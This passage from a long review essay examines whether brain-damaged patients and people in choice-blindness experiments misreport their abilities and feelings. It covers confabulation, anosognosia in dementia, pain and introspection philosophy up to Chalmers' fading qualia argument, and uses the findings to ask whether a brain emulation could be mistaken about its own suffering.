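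Patients who act on their confabulations leave little doubt that they are sincere. Schnider describes a 58-year-old woman in hospital who was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, though her child was over 30. A tax accountant walked out of the hospital because he believed a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting. Schnider's *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013) adds a retired psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients of her own. These stories usually contain real elements, such as a job the patient once had or a child who has since grown up.

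Pointing out the contradiction does not help much. One patient in Berne thought he was in Bordeaux. He agreed that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" Such patients can give a sensible account of their plans for the day and appear normal to anyone who does not know their circumstances. Their general knowledge and older memories are typically intact, so, as with anosognosia, a listener who tested them on history or their childhood would probably conclude that they were reliable.

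### Memories that do not belong to the present

Schnider observes that a healthy brain constantly brings up memories unrelated to the present. You may think of an old job, for example, without concluding that you are late for work. He proposes that something in the brain marks such memories as not referring to the present, and that this marking fails in spontaneous confabulators.

He tests the idea with a picture task. The patient watches a long series of pictures and has to point out every one that has appeared before. This is simple in the first run, because any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. An hour later the patient sees the same pictures in a new order and has to point out only those that repeat within this second run. By then all the pictures look familiar, so the patient has to sense whether each one is familiar from a few moments ago or from the earlier run.

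Healthy people and amnesic patients who did not confabulate did about as well in the second run as in the first, but the spontaneous confabulators did much worse. Each of them had a larger rise in false alarms (wrongly claiming to have already seen a picture in the current run) than anyone in the other two groups. Many were no worse than other amnesic patients in the first run, so poor learning could not explain the difference.

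If new experiences left only weak memories in these patients, so that old memories dominated, the patients should miss many of the true repeats within a run. If instead they were failing to suppress old memories, their false alarms should increase with every run, because each run added to the stock of irrelevant memories. Schnider and a colleague gave patients four runs, with pauses of one, five and 30 minutes between them, and the confabulators' false alarms rose sharply. Schnider's group also followed eight patients for five years, and only those who had stopped confabulating returned to normal on the second run.

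Among patients of this kind without dementia or acute confusion, all those with clearly bounded damage had injuries to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or to regions directly connected with it. This area lies on the underside of the frontal lobes, above the eyes, and becomes active when healthy people do the task. Scalp electrodes detect a distinct response 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture that is familiar only from an earlier run, while the signals associated with recognising a picture appear at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that the brain determines whether a memory belongs to the present before the person is aware of what the memory is about.

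If that is right, it helps explain why these patients are so sure of themselves. By the time they are aware of a misfiled memory, it already seems to be about the present, so they have no chance to doubt it. They may also store it again as something that really happened. Schnider reports that confabulating patients sometimes remember events they have only talked about as though they had lived through them, so questioning a patient closely could in principle create further false memories.

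### Failing to check what memory retrieves

Other researchers, including Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa, attribute confabulation to a failure to check memories. On their account, a person recalling an event works out what to look for, retrieves something that seems to match, and compares it with other things they know before accepting it. Most of us have "remembered" locking a door and then realised that the memory was from the day before. Frontal damage may leave patients able to retrieve memories but unable to check them, so they accept whatever comes up first. This fits Henry, who apparently did not notice, until somebody asked, that being married for four months was hard to reconcile with having four children.

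Schnider objects that a general failure of checking does not explain why spontaneous confabulators are confused about the present in particular, and that supporters of this explanation had not said what standard the brain would use to judge a memory true. In his patients, ordinary tests of planning and self-control did not distinguish the spontaneous confabulators from people with equally bad amnesia. But a study of brain-injured patients in *Confabulation*, by Bajo, Fleminger and colleagues, gives the checking explanation some support. Patients who confabulated more severely tended to have lost more autobiographical memory and to make more mistakes on tests such as estimating how fast a horse gallops, where checking should catch an implausible answer. Over nine months, the patients who improved on these measures also confabulated less.

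The two accounts may describe different patients. *Forms of confabulation* found that confabulation that patients act on was strongly associated with failure on two tests of telling present from past memories. False answers to questions were associated with inflexible thinking, a tendency to fill gaps in memory, and failure on only one of the two tests. Wrong words in a memory test were not associated with anything in particular. So the failure to suppress old memories better explains the mother and the tax accountant, and weak checking may explain many of the false answers patients give in an interview.

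Patients seem to confabulate when something comes to mind from memory that feels like the answer. An older theory was that they do it to fill gaps in their memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. Schnider tested this with questions that nobody could answer, such as "Where is Premola?" and "Who is Princess Lolita?", and found that confabulators were no more likely than other amnesic patients to make something up. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* also reports that confabulating patients do not invent answers to questions such as what they did on 13 March 1985, for which "I don't know" is the normal reply. Gap-filling may still contribute to some false answers, but patients who can say "I don't know" to such questions are not simply refusing to admit ignorance.

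### An explanation from the half of the brain that talks

A person can also give a fluent false account when the parts of the brain that support speech and reasoning are largely intact. The best-known evidence comes from people whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. After the operation, each half receives visual input only from the opposite side of the visual field and has little access to the other half's input. In most people, only the left half can produce speech.

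In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients two pictures at once. A picture of a chicken's foot went to the left half of his brain, and a snowy scene went to the right half. He then chose matching pictures from a set of cards. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a shovel, presumably for the snow. When Gazzaniga asked him why, the patient answered that the foot went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

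The half of the brain that gave this answer had seen the left hand point to the shovel but had never seen the snow. An accurate answer would have been "I don't know why I chose that," but the patient gave a sensible reason, apparently without noticing that he had just come up with it. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains what he called an interpreter, a process that continually explains the person's behaviour using whatever information it has.

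Few people have had this operation, and their brains were unusual even before it, so the conclusion may not generalize. A single answer about a shovel could also have been an unlabelled guess. But unlike in the clinical cases, the experimenters knew the real cause of the action and knew that the speaking half of the brain had no access to it. The explanation sounded normal because the patient's ability to give explanations was intact, even though the patient lacked a piece of information and any sign that it was missing.

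### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

In a 1977 article, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that healthy people, too, often cannot say what influenced their own judgements. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that consciousness researchers cited the article constantly but nobody was running a research programme to follow it up. They had devised an experiment to fill that gap.

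*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive face. The experimenters then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People objected at the time on only 13% of these trials. On most of the others, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

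*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* also compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with those they gave for swapped ones. The two sets did not differ significantly on any of several measures, including how certain, specific and emotional the wording was. A reader with only the transcript would have had no good way to tell which explanations were for choices the speaker had never made.

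Other teams have found the effect in many settings, though detection rates vary widely. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents objected to about 10% of the swaps, while children objected to about half or more in most conditions. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people saw three altered versions of their own earlier ratings and detected 40.5% of the changes. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people have even shown a stronger liking for the option they had rejected, just after the experimenter presented it as their choice.

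People may notice the swap but be too polite or too puzzled to mention it. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews with the participants afterwards had ruled this out. But when asked at the end, more than half of the adolescents said that they had noticed something. This does not prove much by itself, because people who have just learned about a trick may like to think that they saw through it.

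Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of each person's choices. The participants objected to 56% of the swaps. At the end, they looked at a sheet with all the pairs and marked the ones they thought the experimenters had swapped. They marked 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and rarely marked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they let pass. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

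A second experiment, with 23 people, showed black-and-white faces, which are closer to the photographs used in 2005. The participants objected to 60% of the swaps but could later pick out only 29% of those they let pass. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither mentioned nor remembered. An earlier team had interpreted similar pupil changes as mental effort without awareness, but Grassi and colleagues take them as a sign that people noticed. They also acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to sleight-of-hand experiments, where a person would have to doubt either their own memory or the experimenter.

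Choice blindness is therefore weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it seemed in 2005. Some of the people in these experiments knew they were explaining a choice they hadn't made, so their accounts were fluent but not sincere. But this makes fluency look even less informative to a listener, because people can give a detailed and confident account of a choice whether they made it, wrongly think they made it, or are just playing along.

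### Do confabulators improve on reality?

Several researchers have argued that patients invent mostly pleasant things. If so, their false accounts would at least err in a predictable direction. In 2004 Aikaterini Fotopoulou, Mark Solms and Oliver Turnbull described a patient whose confabulations they called "wishful", and Turnbull published a second paper that year on the pleasantness of false beliefs. On this view, confabulating helps people manage their feelings, an idea that Turnbull and Christian Salas develop in a later review, *Confabulation*. The idea has some intuitive appeal, since someone with severe amnesia may well prefer being a busy accountant to being a patient on a ward.

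To test whether the pattern holds beyond single cases, Fotopoulou, Conway and Solms (2007), in *Confabulation*, gave a recognition test to amnesic patients with and without confabulation, using pleasant and unpleasant events set in the past, present or future. According to *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Fotopoulou's group observed a pleasant bias in what patients confabulated, and another team described a similar bias in false recall and recognition. That paper, which comes from Schnider's side of the debate, found, as its title states, that positive emotion did not affect how the brain tells present from past memories.

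Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman (2010), in *Confabulations are emotionally charged, but not always for the best*, studied 24 patients with memory disorders, who talked about their lives in two tests of autobiographical memory. Two judges rated each statement as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. Many statements were neutral, but confabulations were more likely than true memories to be emotional, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The pattern was the same whether or not the damage extended to the part of the frontal lobes that researchers most often connect with confabulation.

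The study is small, and ratings by two judges are a rough measure. It still seems the better guide to what a confabulating patient is likely to say, because it compares each group of false memories with true ones from the same patients and doesn't depend on a striking case. Proponents of the pleasant bias can reply that some patients clearly do describe things as better than they are, and Bajo's results don't rule that out. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* notes that other work has also found confabulations with unpleasant content, but accepts that wishes play a part in some cases.

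If confabulations can be unpleasant as well as pleasant, unhappy reports need checking too. A consistent bias towards the pleasant would have let listeners discount cheerful reports and take unhappy ones more seriously. Without that bias, a patient might sincerely describe a bereavement, an assault or a night of pain that never happened. By the same reasoning, an emulation that confabulated could tell its makers that it had spent the night in terror when it had not. This is an inference from the results of Bajo and her colleagues, who do not discuss emulations.

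A false account might still reveal how someone feels. Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman found that the emotional tone of patients' memories, both true and false, was correlated with their current mood. Someone who tells a grim story about an event that never happened may therefore be feeling low, and it would be a mistake to ignore the complaint because the story was false. But the patients rated their own moods, so the correlation is between two self-reports.

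## Do brain-damaged patients misreport how well they are?

The evidence that brain damage makes people misreport how they feel is much weaker than the evidence that it makes them misreport what they can do. A stroke patient who says her paralysed arm moves is wrong about the arm, but if she adds that she feels fine, she may well be right, perhaps because she believes the arm works.

Most of the relevant studies concern dementia. Estimates of how many people with Alzheimer's disease have anosognosia, usually for their failing memory, range from 20% to 80%, depending on the method. Researchers often ask these patients to rate their own quality of life and ask a carer to rate it too. The carer's rating is a proxy report, a judgement of someone's well-being by a relative, carer or clinician.

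### Two ratings of the same life

Conde-Sala, Reñé-Ramírez and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical Differences in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease*, interviewed 164 outpatients near Barcelona and, separately, their carers. Both rated the patient's quality of life on the QoL-AD, a scale with 13 items such as energy, family and money. Each item scores from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), so totals run from 13 to 52. To measure anosognosia, they asked patient and carer the same 30 questions about the patient's difficulties and subtracted one score from the other. They counted a difference of 32 points or more, out of a possible 90, as severe anosognosia.

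| Patients | Own rating | Carer's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No or mild anosognosia (69) | 34.0 | 30.1 | 3.9 |
| Severe anosognosia (95) | 35.9 | 24.6 | 11.3 |

The patients with severe anosognosia rated their lives only 1.9 points higher than the other patients rated theirs, while their carers rated those lives 5.5 points lower than the other patients' carers did. The carers' lower ratings therefore account for about three quarters of the extra disagreement between patients and carers.

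Even the 1.9 points may not involve a mistake about feelings, because patients also rate their memory and their ability to do chores. A man who does not know that his memory is failing may rate it good rather than poor, which adds two points to his total even if he reports his feelings accurately.

A further problem is that anosognosia is itself measured by how much the patient and carer disagree. A carer who takes a bleak view of everything will report many difficulties, which raises the patient's anosognosia score, and will also give the patient's life a low rating. A patient who calls everything fine will report few difficulties, which also raises the score, and will rate his own life highly. Some link between anosognosia and the gap between the two life ratings would therefore appear even if nobody were mistaken about the patient's feelings.

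The effect seems to grow as the disease advances. In mild dementia, the self-ratings of patients with and without severe anosognosia did not differ significantly. Among those without it, average self-ratings fell from 35.0 in mild dementia to 29.8 in the most advanced stage, though that last group had only five patients. Among those with severe anosognosia, average self-ratings fell from 37.0 to 35.3, which could easily be chance. A two-year follow-up of 221 patients at the same clinic, *Effects of anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms on the quality of life* (Conde-Sala, Turró-Garriga and colleagues, 2016), found that patients' ratings of their lives stayed about the same while their minds and everyday abilities declined and their carers' ratings fell. Only 127 patients remained at the end, and those who dropped out had been more impaired and had more anosognosia at the start.

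A larger British study did not use carers' opinions in its comparison. Alexander, Martyr and colleagues (2021), in *Does awareness of condition help people with mild-to-moderate dementia to live well?*, asked 917 people about nine kinds of difficulty typical of dementia, and 83 acknowledged none. These 83 averaged 41.0 on the QoL-AD, against 36.5 for everyone else. They scored 71 out of 100, against 60 for the others, on the WHO-5, a short questionnaire about positive feelings such as cheerfulness and calm. Of the 83, 8% scored as depressed, compared with 31% of the others.

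The unaware group did slightly worse on cognitive tests, and their carers described them as less able to manage everyday tasks, so the difference wasn't simply due to better health. It also can't come only from people overrating their abilities, since the WHO-5 doesn't ask about memory or chores. But in this study both awareness and wellbeing were judged from patients' own answers, and somebody who habitually says that things are fine will deny difficulties and report good spirits whatever the truth. Alexander and colleagues recognise this and add that the habit may help people stay content. Some people in the unaware group also rated their lives lower than some who knew their diagnosis well.

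Woods, Nelis and colleagues (2014) tried to get around such problems in *What contributes to a good quality of life in early dementia?* They measured awareness in several ways in 101 people. One measure, which did not rely on a carer, compared how well people thought they had done on a memory test with how well they had done. Most of the measures, including this one, were unrelated to self-rated quality of life. The two exceptions were disagreements between patient and carer about memory and about everyday tasks. Patients' mood and view of themselves accounted for the link. Woods and colleagues conclude that self-reports in early dementia are valid, but the Barcelona results suggest that this conclusion might not extend to later stages.

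A 2026 review by Jordán de Urríes Bonal, Ramos Campos and Jordán de Urríes Vega, covering 12 studies, links anosognosia to significantly lower quality of life for both patients and carers, which appears to contradict the self-ratings. But carers' ratings of patients would produce the same result, as they did in Barcelona, so such a finding means little unless we know who rated the patients.

### Other kinds of brain damage

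Unawareness of illness does not always seem to make people's reports too rosy. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome often confabulate and have little insight into their illness. Rensen, de Waal-Gordijn and Kessels (2025), in *Validity and Sensitivity to Change of a Self-Report Quality of Life Measure*, studied 116 of them in Dutch care homes. Patients and the professional carers who knew them best answered matching questions about ten areas of life. Their average ratings did not differ significantly in six areas. In the other four, the patients rated their lives as worse than the carers did, reporting more loneliness, more negative feelings, less autonomy and less of a sense of being at home.

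If asked, these patients would probably have said something true and useful that the staff had missed. The agreement in the other six areas is weaker evidence than it looks, because patients could ask the carers who were rating them for help with the questionnaire. When 58 patients answered again about five months later, the carers reported improvement in five areas, while the patients reported none. Rensen and colleagues suggest that people with such poor memories may not notice or remember that things have changed. They also cite a 2023 study of a similar group, in which the less aware patients did report a better quality of life.

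Most people with a moderate or severe traumatic brain injury, such as from a car crash or a fall, have impaired self-awareness, according to *Clinician reports of self-awareness after traumatic brain injury* (Mamman, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). *Understanding the Barriers of Implementing a Self-Awareness Assessment in Occupational Therapy Practice* describes a model that divides self-awareness into what people know about their abilities before a task and how well they monitor themselves during it. For example, a man might wrongly say that he can cook, and then either notice or fail to notice that he has burned the dinner.

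Neither part is about feelings, and as a group these patients do not report being well. *Biopsychosocial factors of quality of life*, a review of research on moderate to severe injuries, reports that most studies found low scores in every area of life, and puts the risk of depression at twice that of other people. If poor self-awareness reliably produced cheerful reports, a group in which it is so common should look more contented. But averages cannot show whether the least aware patients are the most cheerful. A patient who doesn't know that his judgement is poor may also still know that he has lost his job and his friends.

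*Functional connectivity underlying cognitive and psychiatric symptoms in post-COVID-19 syndrome* found a large difference in self-reported health between 26 patients with anosognosia after COVID-19 and 76 without it. The unaware patients reported less fatigue and scored better on a general health questionnaire, except on physical pain, where the difference was not significant. On a 100-point measure of how far physical health limits everyday activity, where higher scores mean fewer limits, they averaged 92 and the aware patients 58. They also reported less physical breathlessness, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much it distressed them. This hints that reports of abilities and symptoms can become less accurate than reports of raw discomfort, although the fatigue scores do not fit this pattern, and some of the unaware patients may have been less ill.

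### Happier, mistaken or badly observed

Suppose a woman with dementia, unaware of her condition, rates her life highly, and her daughter rates it poorly. The mother may be happier than she would be if she knew what she had lost. She may be unhappy and misreport it. Or the daughter may be exhausted and see her mother's life as worse than it is. More than one of these can be true at once.

Each explanation predicts something different. The predictions below are inferences, and the studies described so far were not designed to test them against each other.

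| What to look at | If patients are happier | If patients misreport | If carers are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' ratings of the patient's face, voice and behaviour | Match the patient's words | Worse than the patient's words | Match the patient's words |
| What happens when the patient learns of the loss | Words and outward signs both become sadder | Words become sadder but outward signs change little | No particular prediction |
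| What happens when the carer gets some rest | Carer's rating stays the same | Carer's rating stays the same | Carer's rating rises |

Good evidence suggests that carers view patients' condition too negatively, or at least differently from the patients. In Barcelona, carers of patients with severe anosognosia scored higher on a measure of burden, 56 against 43 on a scale from 22 to 110. *Factors Associated with Self and Informant Ratings of the Quality of Life* covers 351 people with dementia in care homes, 226 of whom could rate their own quality of life. Family members' ratings were 7.2 points lower on the QoL-AD than the residents' own, and ratings were lower when the carer was distressed.

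But relatives' exhaustion cannot be the whole explanation, because the care-home staff rated the residents 7.8 points lower. Carers may judge quality of life by different things than patients do. In *Investigation of the Factors Affecting Quality of Life in Patients*, a study of 73 people with Alzheimer's disease, carers' ratings depended mainly on how independently the patient managed everyday tasks, while patients' own ratings depended on depression and cognition. Asking carers to take the patient's point of view doesn't remove the gap. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* asked relatives of 63 care-home residents to answer once from their own point of view and once as they thought the resident would, and the relatives' scores were lower than the residents' own both times.

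Carer bias also cannot explain why the 83 unaware people in the British study rated their own lives higher than other patients rated theirs. Either the unaware people were happier or they misreported.

They plausibly were happier, since someone who does not know that she has dementia has one less thing to grieve over. Patients' ratings also reflect their mood, at least early in the disease. In *The influence of neuropsychiatric and functional changes on quality of life* (Novelli and Caramelli, 2010), 30 people with mild Alzheimer's disease gave lower ratings the more depressed they were. The correlation was −0.76 for a depression questionnaire they filled in themselves, and still −0.53 for the Cornell scale, which relies partly on what a carer says. In the care homes, residents rated their lives lower if they were in pain, had fallen or had been physically restrained, a pattern we would not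 expect if they said "fine" regardless of how they were.

The best evidence for misreporting in these studies concerns depression. When the Barcelona patients answered a depression questionnaire themselves, 20% of those with severe anosognosia reached the threshold for probable depression, compared with 36% of the rest. But carers rated the severe group as no less depressed than the others, and if anything slightly more. Perhaps these patients were as sad as the others and did not say so. However, their carers also rated them as much more apathetic, and carers may easily mistake apathy for sadness. Conde-Sala and colleagues trust patients' own answers in early dementia but are less sure about them later.

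Carers' different standards probably explain most of the gap between their ratings and patients' own, and some unaware patients probably are happier. Patients may also misreport how well they are, but this is unproven. Following the same people as their awareness changes would help to settle the question, though researchers would need to record their faces and behaviour as well as their words. Such a study is feasible because some people become more aware of their condition several years after diagnosis, as Alexander, Martyr and Clare found in *Changes in awareness of condition in people with mild-to-moderate dementia*.

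### Mood in patients who deny paralysis

Stroke patients who deny their paralysis often appear untroubled, and Beccherle and colleagues note that people with right-sided brain damage may even joke about it. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* recounts that some of Babinski's patients had dreaded paralysis for years before it happened, and then seemed to ignore it. An observer might conclude that these patients feel no distress, or that they feel it but do not report it.

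Besharati and colleagues, who found that criticism briefly improved patients' awareness of their paralysis, also asked the patients to rate their mood from 0 (very unhappy) to 5 (very happy), once after praise and once after criticism. Across both ratings, the eight patients with anosognosia in the main comparison averaged 3.4 and the seven aware patients averaged 2.6. The patients with anosognosia had also scored lower on a depression questionnaire before the experiment.

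Criticism nevertheless made both groups report feeling worse, by similar amounts. Across all the patients, the average rating was 3.8 after praise and 2.2 after criticism. If the patients with anosognosia did misreport their mood, their ratings were too high but still fell when their mood did. Changes in such a person's answers would then be informative even if the answers themselves were unreliable. However, the sample was tiny. The mood question also came after the questions about paralysis, so some patients had only just admitted that their arm did not work, which may have lowered their mood as much as the criticism did.

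Besharati and colleagues suggest that these patients generally "report (rather than experience)" less negative emotion, because they have trouble attributing such feelings to themselves. This is close to claiming that the patients misreport how they feel. But the experiment measured mood only through the patients' own answers, so it could not show that a patient was sadder than she said. In the Swiss study of stroke patients, self-rated mood was not significantly related to anosognosia.

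Other observations suggest that patients can be distressed about their paralysis without acknowledging it. According to Besharati and colleagues, patients with anosognosia react with appropriate negative emotion when researchers refer to their deficits indirectly. Some also become briefly depressed and aware of the paralysis when psychotherapy turns to seemingly unrelated losses. Psychologists call it implicit awareness when someone's behaviour or physiology shows that they have registered something they deny. These patients certainly gave false accounts of their arms, but it is less clear that any of them falsely denied being upset at the time.

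### Feelings without a known cause

People with dementia or amnesia can have a feeling without knowing what caused it. The experiments mostly suggest that they still know how they feel, though some people take not knowing the cause as evidence that they don't.

In 2012 Daniel Mograbi and colleagues gave people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy older people computer tasks that were either very easy or almost impossible. The patients were worse at judging how well they had done, but failure bothered them about as much as it bothered the healthy group, according to both their own reports and their filmed facial expressions. So they misjudged their performance but reported their reactions to it correctly. *Emotional responses to awareness of deficits in Alzheimer's disease* (Dourado, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2009) describes something similar outside the laboratory. Awareness of the deficits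 was good in 52% of mildly affected patients and 17% of moderately affected ones, but emotional responses to the decline, such as sadness or anger at no longer being able to say or do things correctly, were about equally common in both groups. Carers took part in these interviews, so some of the descriptions may be theirs.

The opposite pattern occurs in the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that changes people's conduct and emotions early on. *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?* describes patients who corrected nearly all their errors on a task and slowed down after making one, as healthy people do. But their faces showed no embarrassment or similar emotions, and they did not sweat slightly more, as people usually do when they react emotionally. They could still show other negative emotions normally. If one of these patients had said his mistakes did not embarrass him,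 he would probably have been telling the truth.

Amnesia gives the clearest examples of emotion separating from memory. The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède once hid a pin in his hand and pricked a patient with severe memory loss as they shook hands. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that she was later reluctant to shake his hand but had no specific memory of the prick. In 2010 Justin Feinstein, Melissa Duff and Daniel Tranel showed sad film clips to five patients whose damaged hippocampus left them unable to form lasting new memories. The patients soon forgot most of what they had seen but still felt sad. Happy films had a similar effect. Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel repeated the experiment in 2014 with people who had Alzheimer's disease, and again the emotions outlasted the memory of the films.

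Both film experiments relied on the patients' own reports of sadness, so they are not evidence that such reports are wrong. The patients reported the feeling and had forgotten only its cause. *Like a rolling stone*, on psychotherapy for people with profound amnesia, also describes them as able to feel emotions, learn which experiences are pleasant or unpleasant, and use what they learn to make decisions.

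A listener may still wrongly discount a patient's misery if the patient cannot say what caused it. The same could happen with an emulation that had lost some of its memories. This is an inference from human patients, but it suggests that an emulation's makers should not treat a complaint as mistaken merely because the emulation cannot explain it.

### Pain that shows on the face

Physical pain is easier to study because an experimenter can cause it and control its strength. In 2007 Miriam Kunz and colleagues applied painful pressure to people with and without dementia and coded the movements of their facial muscles. According to *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, even patients who could no longer give a valid rating in words showed pain in their faces, and patients with dementia reacted more strongly than people without it.

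*Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* reports that people with dementia make the same kinds of movement in pain as other people, such as drawing the eyebrows together and tightening the muscles around the eyes. The reaction therefore does not seem to be a general grimace, and it is plausible that they feel something similar. Their stronger reaction may mean that the pressure hurt them more, or that they had lost some of the restraint with which adults usually hide pain.

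*AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment*, an exploratory 2026 study, suggests that cognitive impairment may change how readily people show emotion. If so, a calm face might reflect apathy rather than comfort, and anyone comparing patients' expressions with what they say would need to allow for that.

The patients in Kunz's study who could not rate their pain did not claim to be comfortable. *Pain in Neurodegenerative Disease* describes this as a loss of self-report that worsens with the impairment, and advises carers to rely more on behaviour as self-report declines.

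Pain may be one of the things people report most reliably, if they can still answer. Care-home residents in pain rated their lives lower, and the post-COVID patients with anosognosia reported doing better in many other areas but not significantly better on pain. A patient who sincerely said that the pressure did not hurt, but winced harder as it increased, would be a more convincing case of a false report. Even that might not show hidden suffering, since some people with brain damage feel pain but say it does not bother them.

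## Can anyone be wrong about their own suffering?

Many philosophers have held that people cannot be wrong about their own suffering, because seeming to feel pain is the same as feeling it. If they are right, a conscious emulation that sincerely denies suffering is not suffering, however flawed the scan it was made from. Others think that people often misjudge their own experiences and may misjudge their suffering too.

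### Feeling pain and believing that one feels it

Descartes gave the classic version of the first view in his *Meditations*. He argued that even if he were asleep and the light, noise and heat around him were unreal, he could still be certain that he seemed to see, hear and feel warm.

Pain is the most persuasive example of a feeling that no one can be wrong about. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that something can feel like heat without being heat, but that anything that feels like pain is pain. A man who complains of pain in an amputated foot is wrong about where the pain is, but no sensible doctor would deny that he is in pain.

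This view claims both that anyone who believes they are in pain is in pain, and that anyone who is in pain believes they are. The amputee's pain supports only the first claim, and a suffering emulation that believed it was comfortable would be a counterexample to the second. The second claim is also less obvious. A footballer may notice a broken toe only after the match. Perhaps he felt no pain until then, or he felt it but was too busy to notice, and we cannot tell which from his own account.

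If the way a pain seems is simply the way it feels, the two cannot differ. But a report expresses a judgement, and to make a judgement a person has to attend to the feeling, recognise what kind of feeling it is and find words for it. Descartes's certainty about the feeling does not automatically extend to the judgement. Judging takes brain processes of its own, so brain damage could presumably disrupt it.

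In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that people are "broadly inept" at judging their own current experience, even when they reflect at length in good conditions. People disagree, for example, about how much of what they see is clear at any one moment, whether thinking has a feel of its own beyond the images and feelings that accompany it, and whether emotions are entirely bodily. He doubts that their experiences differ enough to make everyone right. He accepts that some judgements about one's own mind, such as "I am thinking", cannot be false, but only because making them makes them true.

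These examples make it hard to argue that people can never be wrong about their own experience. But somebody who cannot say whether joy is a feeling in the chest can still tell joy from grief, and none of the examples involves a person in agony who believes they are comfortable. Mistakes about mild, constant feelings are more plausible. Daniel Haybron suggested in 2007 that people may stop noticing a persistent mood, such as low-level anxiety, much as they stop hearing a noisy refrigerator until it switches off. An emulation might run for years, so even mild unpleasantness it never noticed could add up to a lot.

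### What brain damage shows about experience

Anton's syndrome may not be a case of someone being wrong about their own experience, because it can be interpreted in at least three ways. The patient may have no visual experience and falsely believe that he has some. Or his brain may still produce visual images, which he mistakes for sight. Georg Goldenberg and colleagues proposed this in 1995 for a patient who was blind from brain damage but could still form mental images. Such a patient would be right that he was having a visual experience but wrong about where it came from, as people are when they dream. Finally, "I can see" may express an old belief about his abilities, which he has never checked against his experience.

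The patient is wrong about what he is experiencing only on the first interpretation. His descriptions of the room do not show which interpretation is right, because he could be describing mental images or confabulating without any. Different patients may also fit different interpretations. Even if some of them have no visual experience, they believe in an experience that is absent, whereas an emulation that wrongly said it was well would be failing to recognise one that was present. Anton's syndrome therefore makes hidden suffering somewhat more plausible, but it is not an example of it.

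Pain asymbolia, a rare condition that Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described in Vienna in the 1920s, is closer to the question. Patients can tell that a pinprick is painful and say where it is, but they do not seem to mind. They may not pull the hand away, and some smile or laugh. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, all with damage that included the insula.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought these patients felt the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. Colin Klein has argued that they have stopped caring about their bodies in the way that normally makes pain matter, which would also explain why they tend not to react to threats. On either account, a patient who says "it hurts, but it doesn't bother me" may be right about both. Being certain that you are in pain would therefore not be the same as being certain that you are suffering, since one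 can occur without the other.

It also seems possible to find a stimulus unpleasant without recognizing it as pain. In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man whose stroke had damaged the areas of cortex that register touch and pain on one side of the body. When they applied a painful laser to the affected hand, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid. But he could not say what it was like, and he rejected every word on a list that included "hot", "burning" and "slight pain".

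If the researchers had asked him only whether he was in pain, he would presumably have said no, and they might have concluded that he was comfortable. He is not an example of someone unaware of suffering, because he knew that something was unpleasant and said so. But his case shows that a person may honestly deny being in pain and still feel something unpleasant. A questionnaire for an emulation should therefore ask separately whether anything feels bad, even if it doesn't feel like pain.

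### The fading qualia argument

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an influential argument for believing what a perfect copy says about its experiences, though his aim was to show which physical systems are conscious. He argues that experience depends only on a system's functional organisation, which is how many parts the system has, which states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail to have the same behavioural dispositions, and if their parts are in corresponding states at the time. Chalmers thinks the level of individual neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

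The argument concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot, a functional isomorph of Chalmers made of silicon chips, feels nothing because silicon is the wrong material.
2. Surgeons could then turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot by degrees. They replace one neuron with a chip that does exactly the same job, then a neighbouring neuron, and so on until none are left.
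3. The functional organisation stays the same throughout, so at every stage the patient behaves as Chalmers would and says what he would say.
4. Chalmers has rich experiences and Robot has none, so somewhere in between they must either vanish suddenly or fade away.
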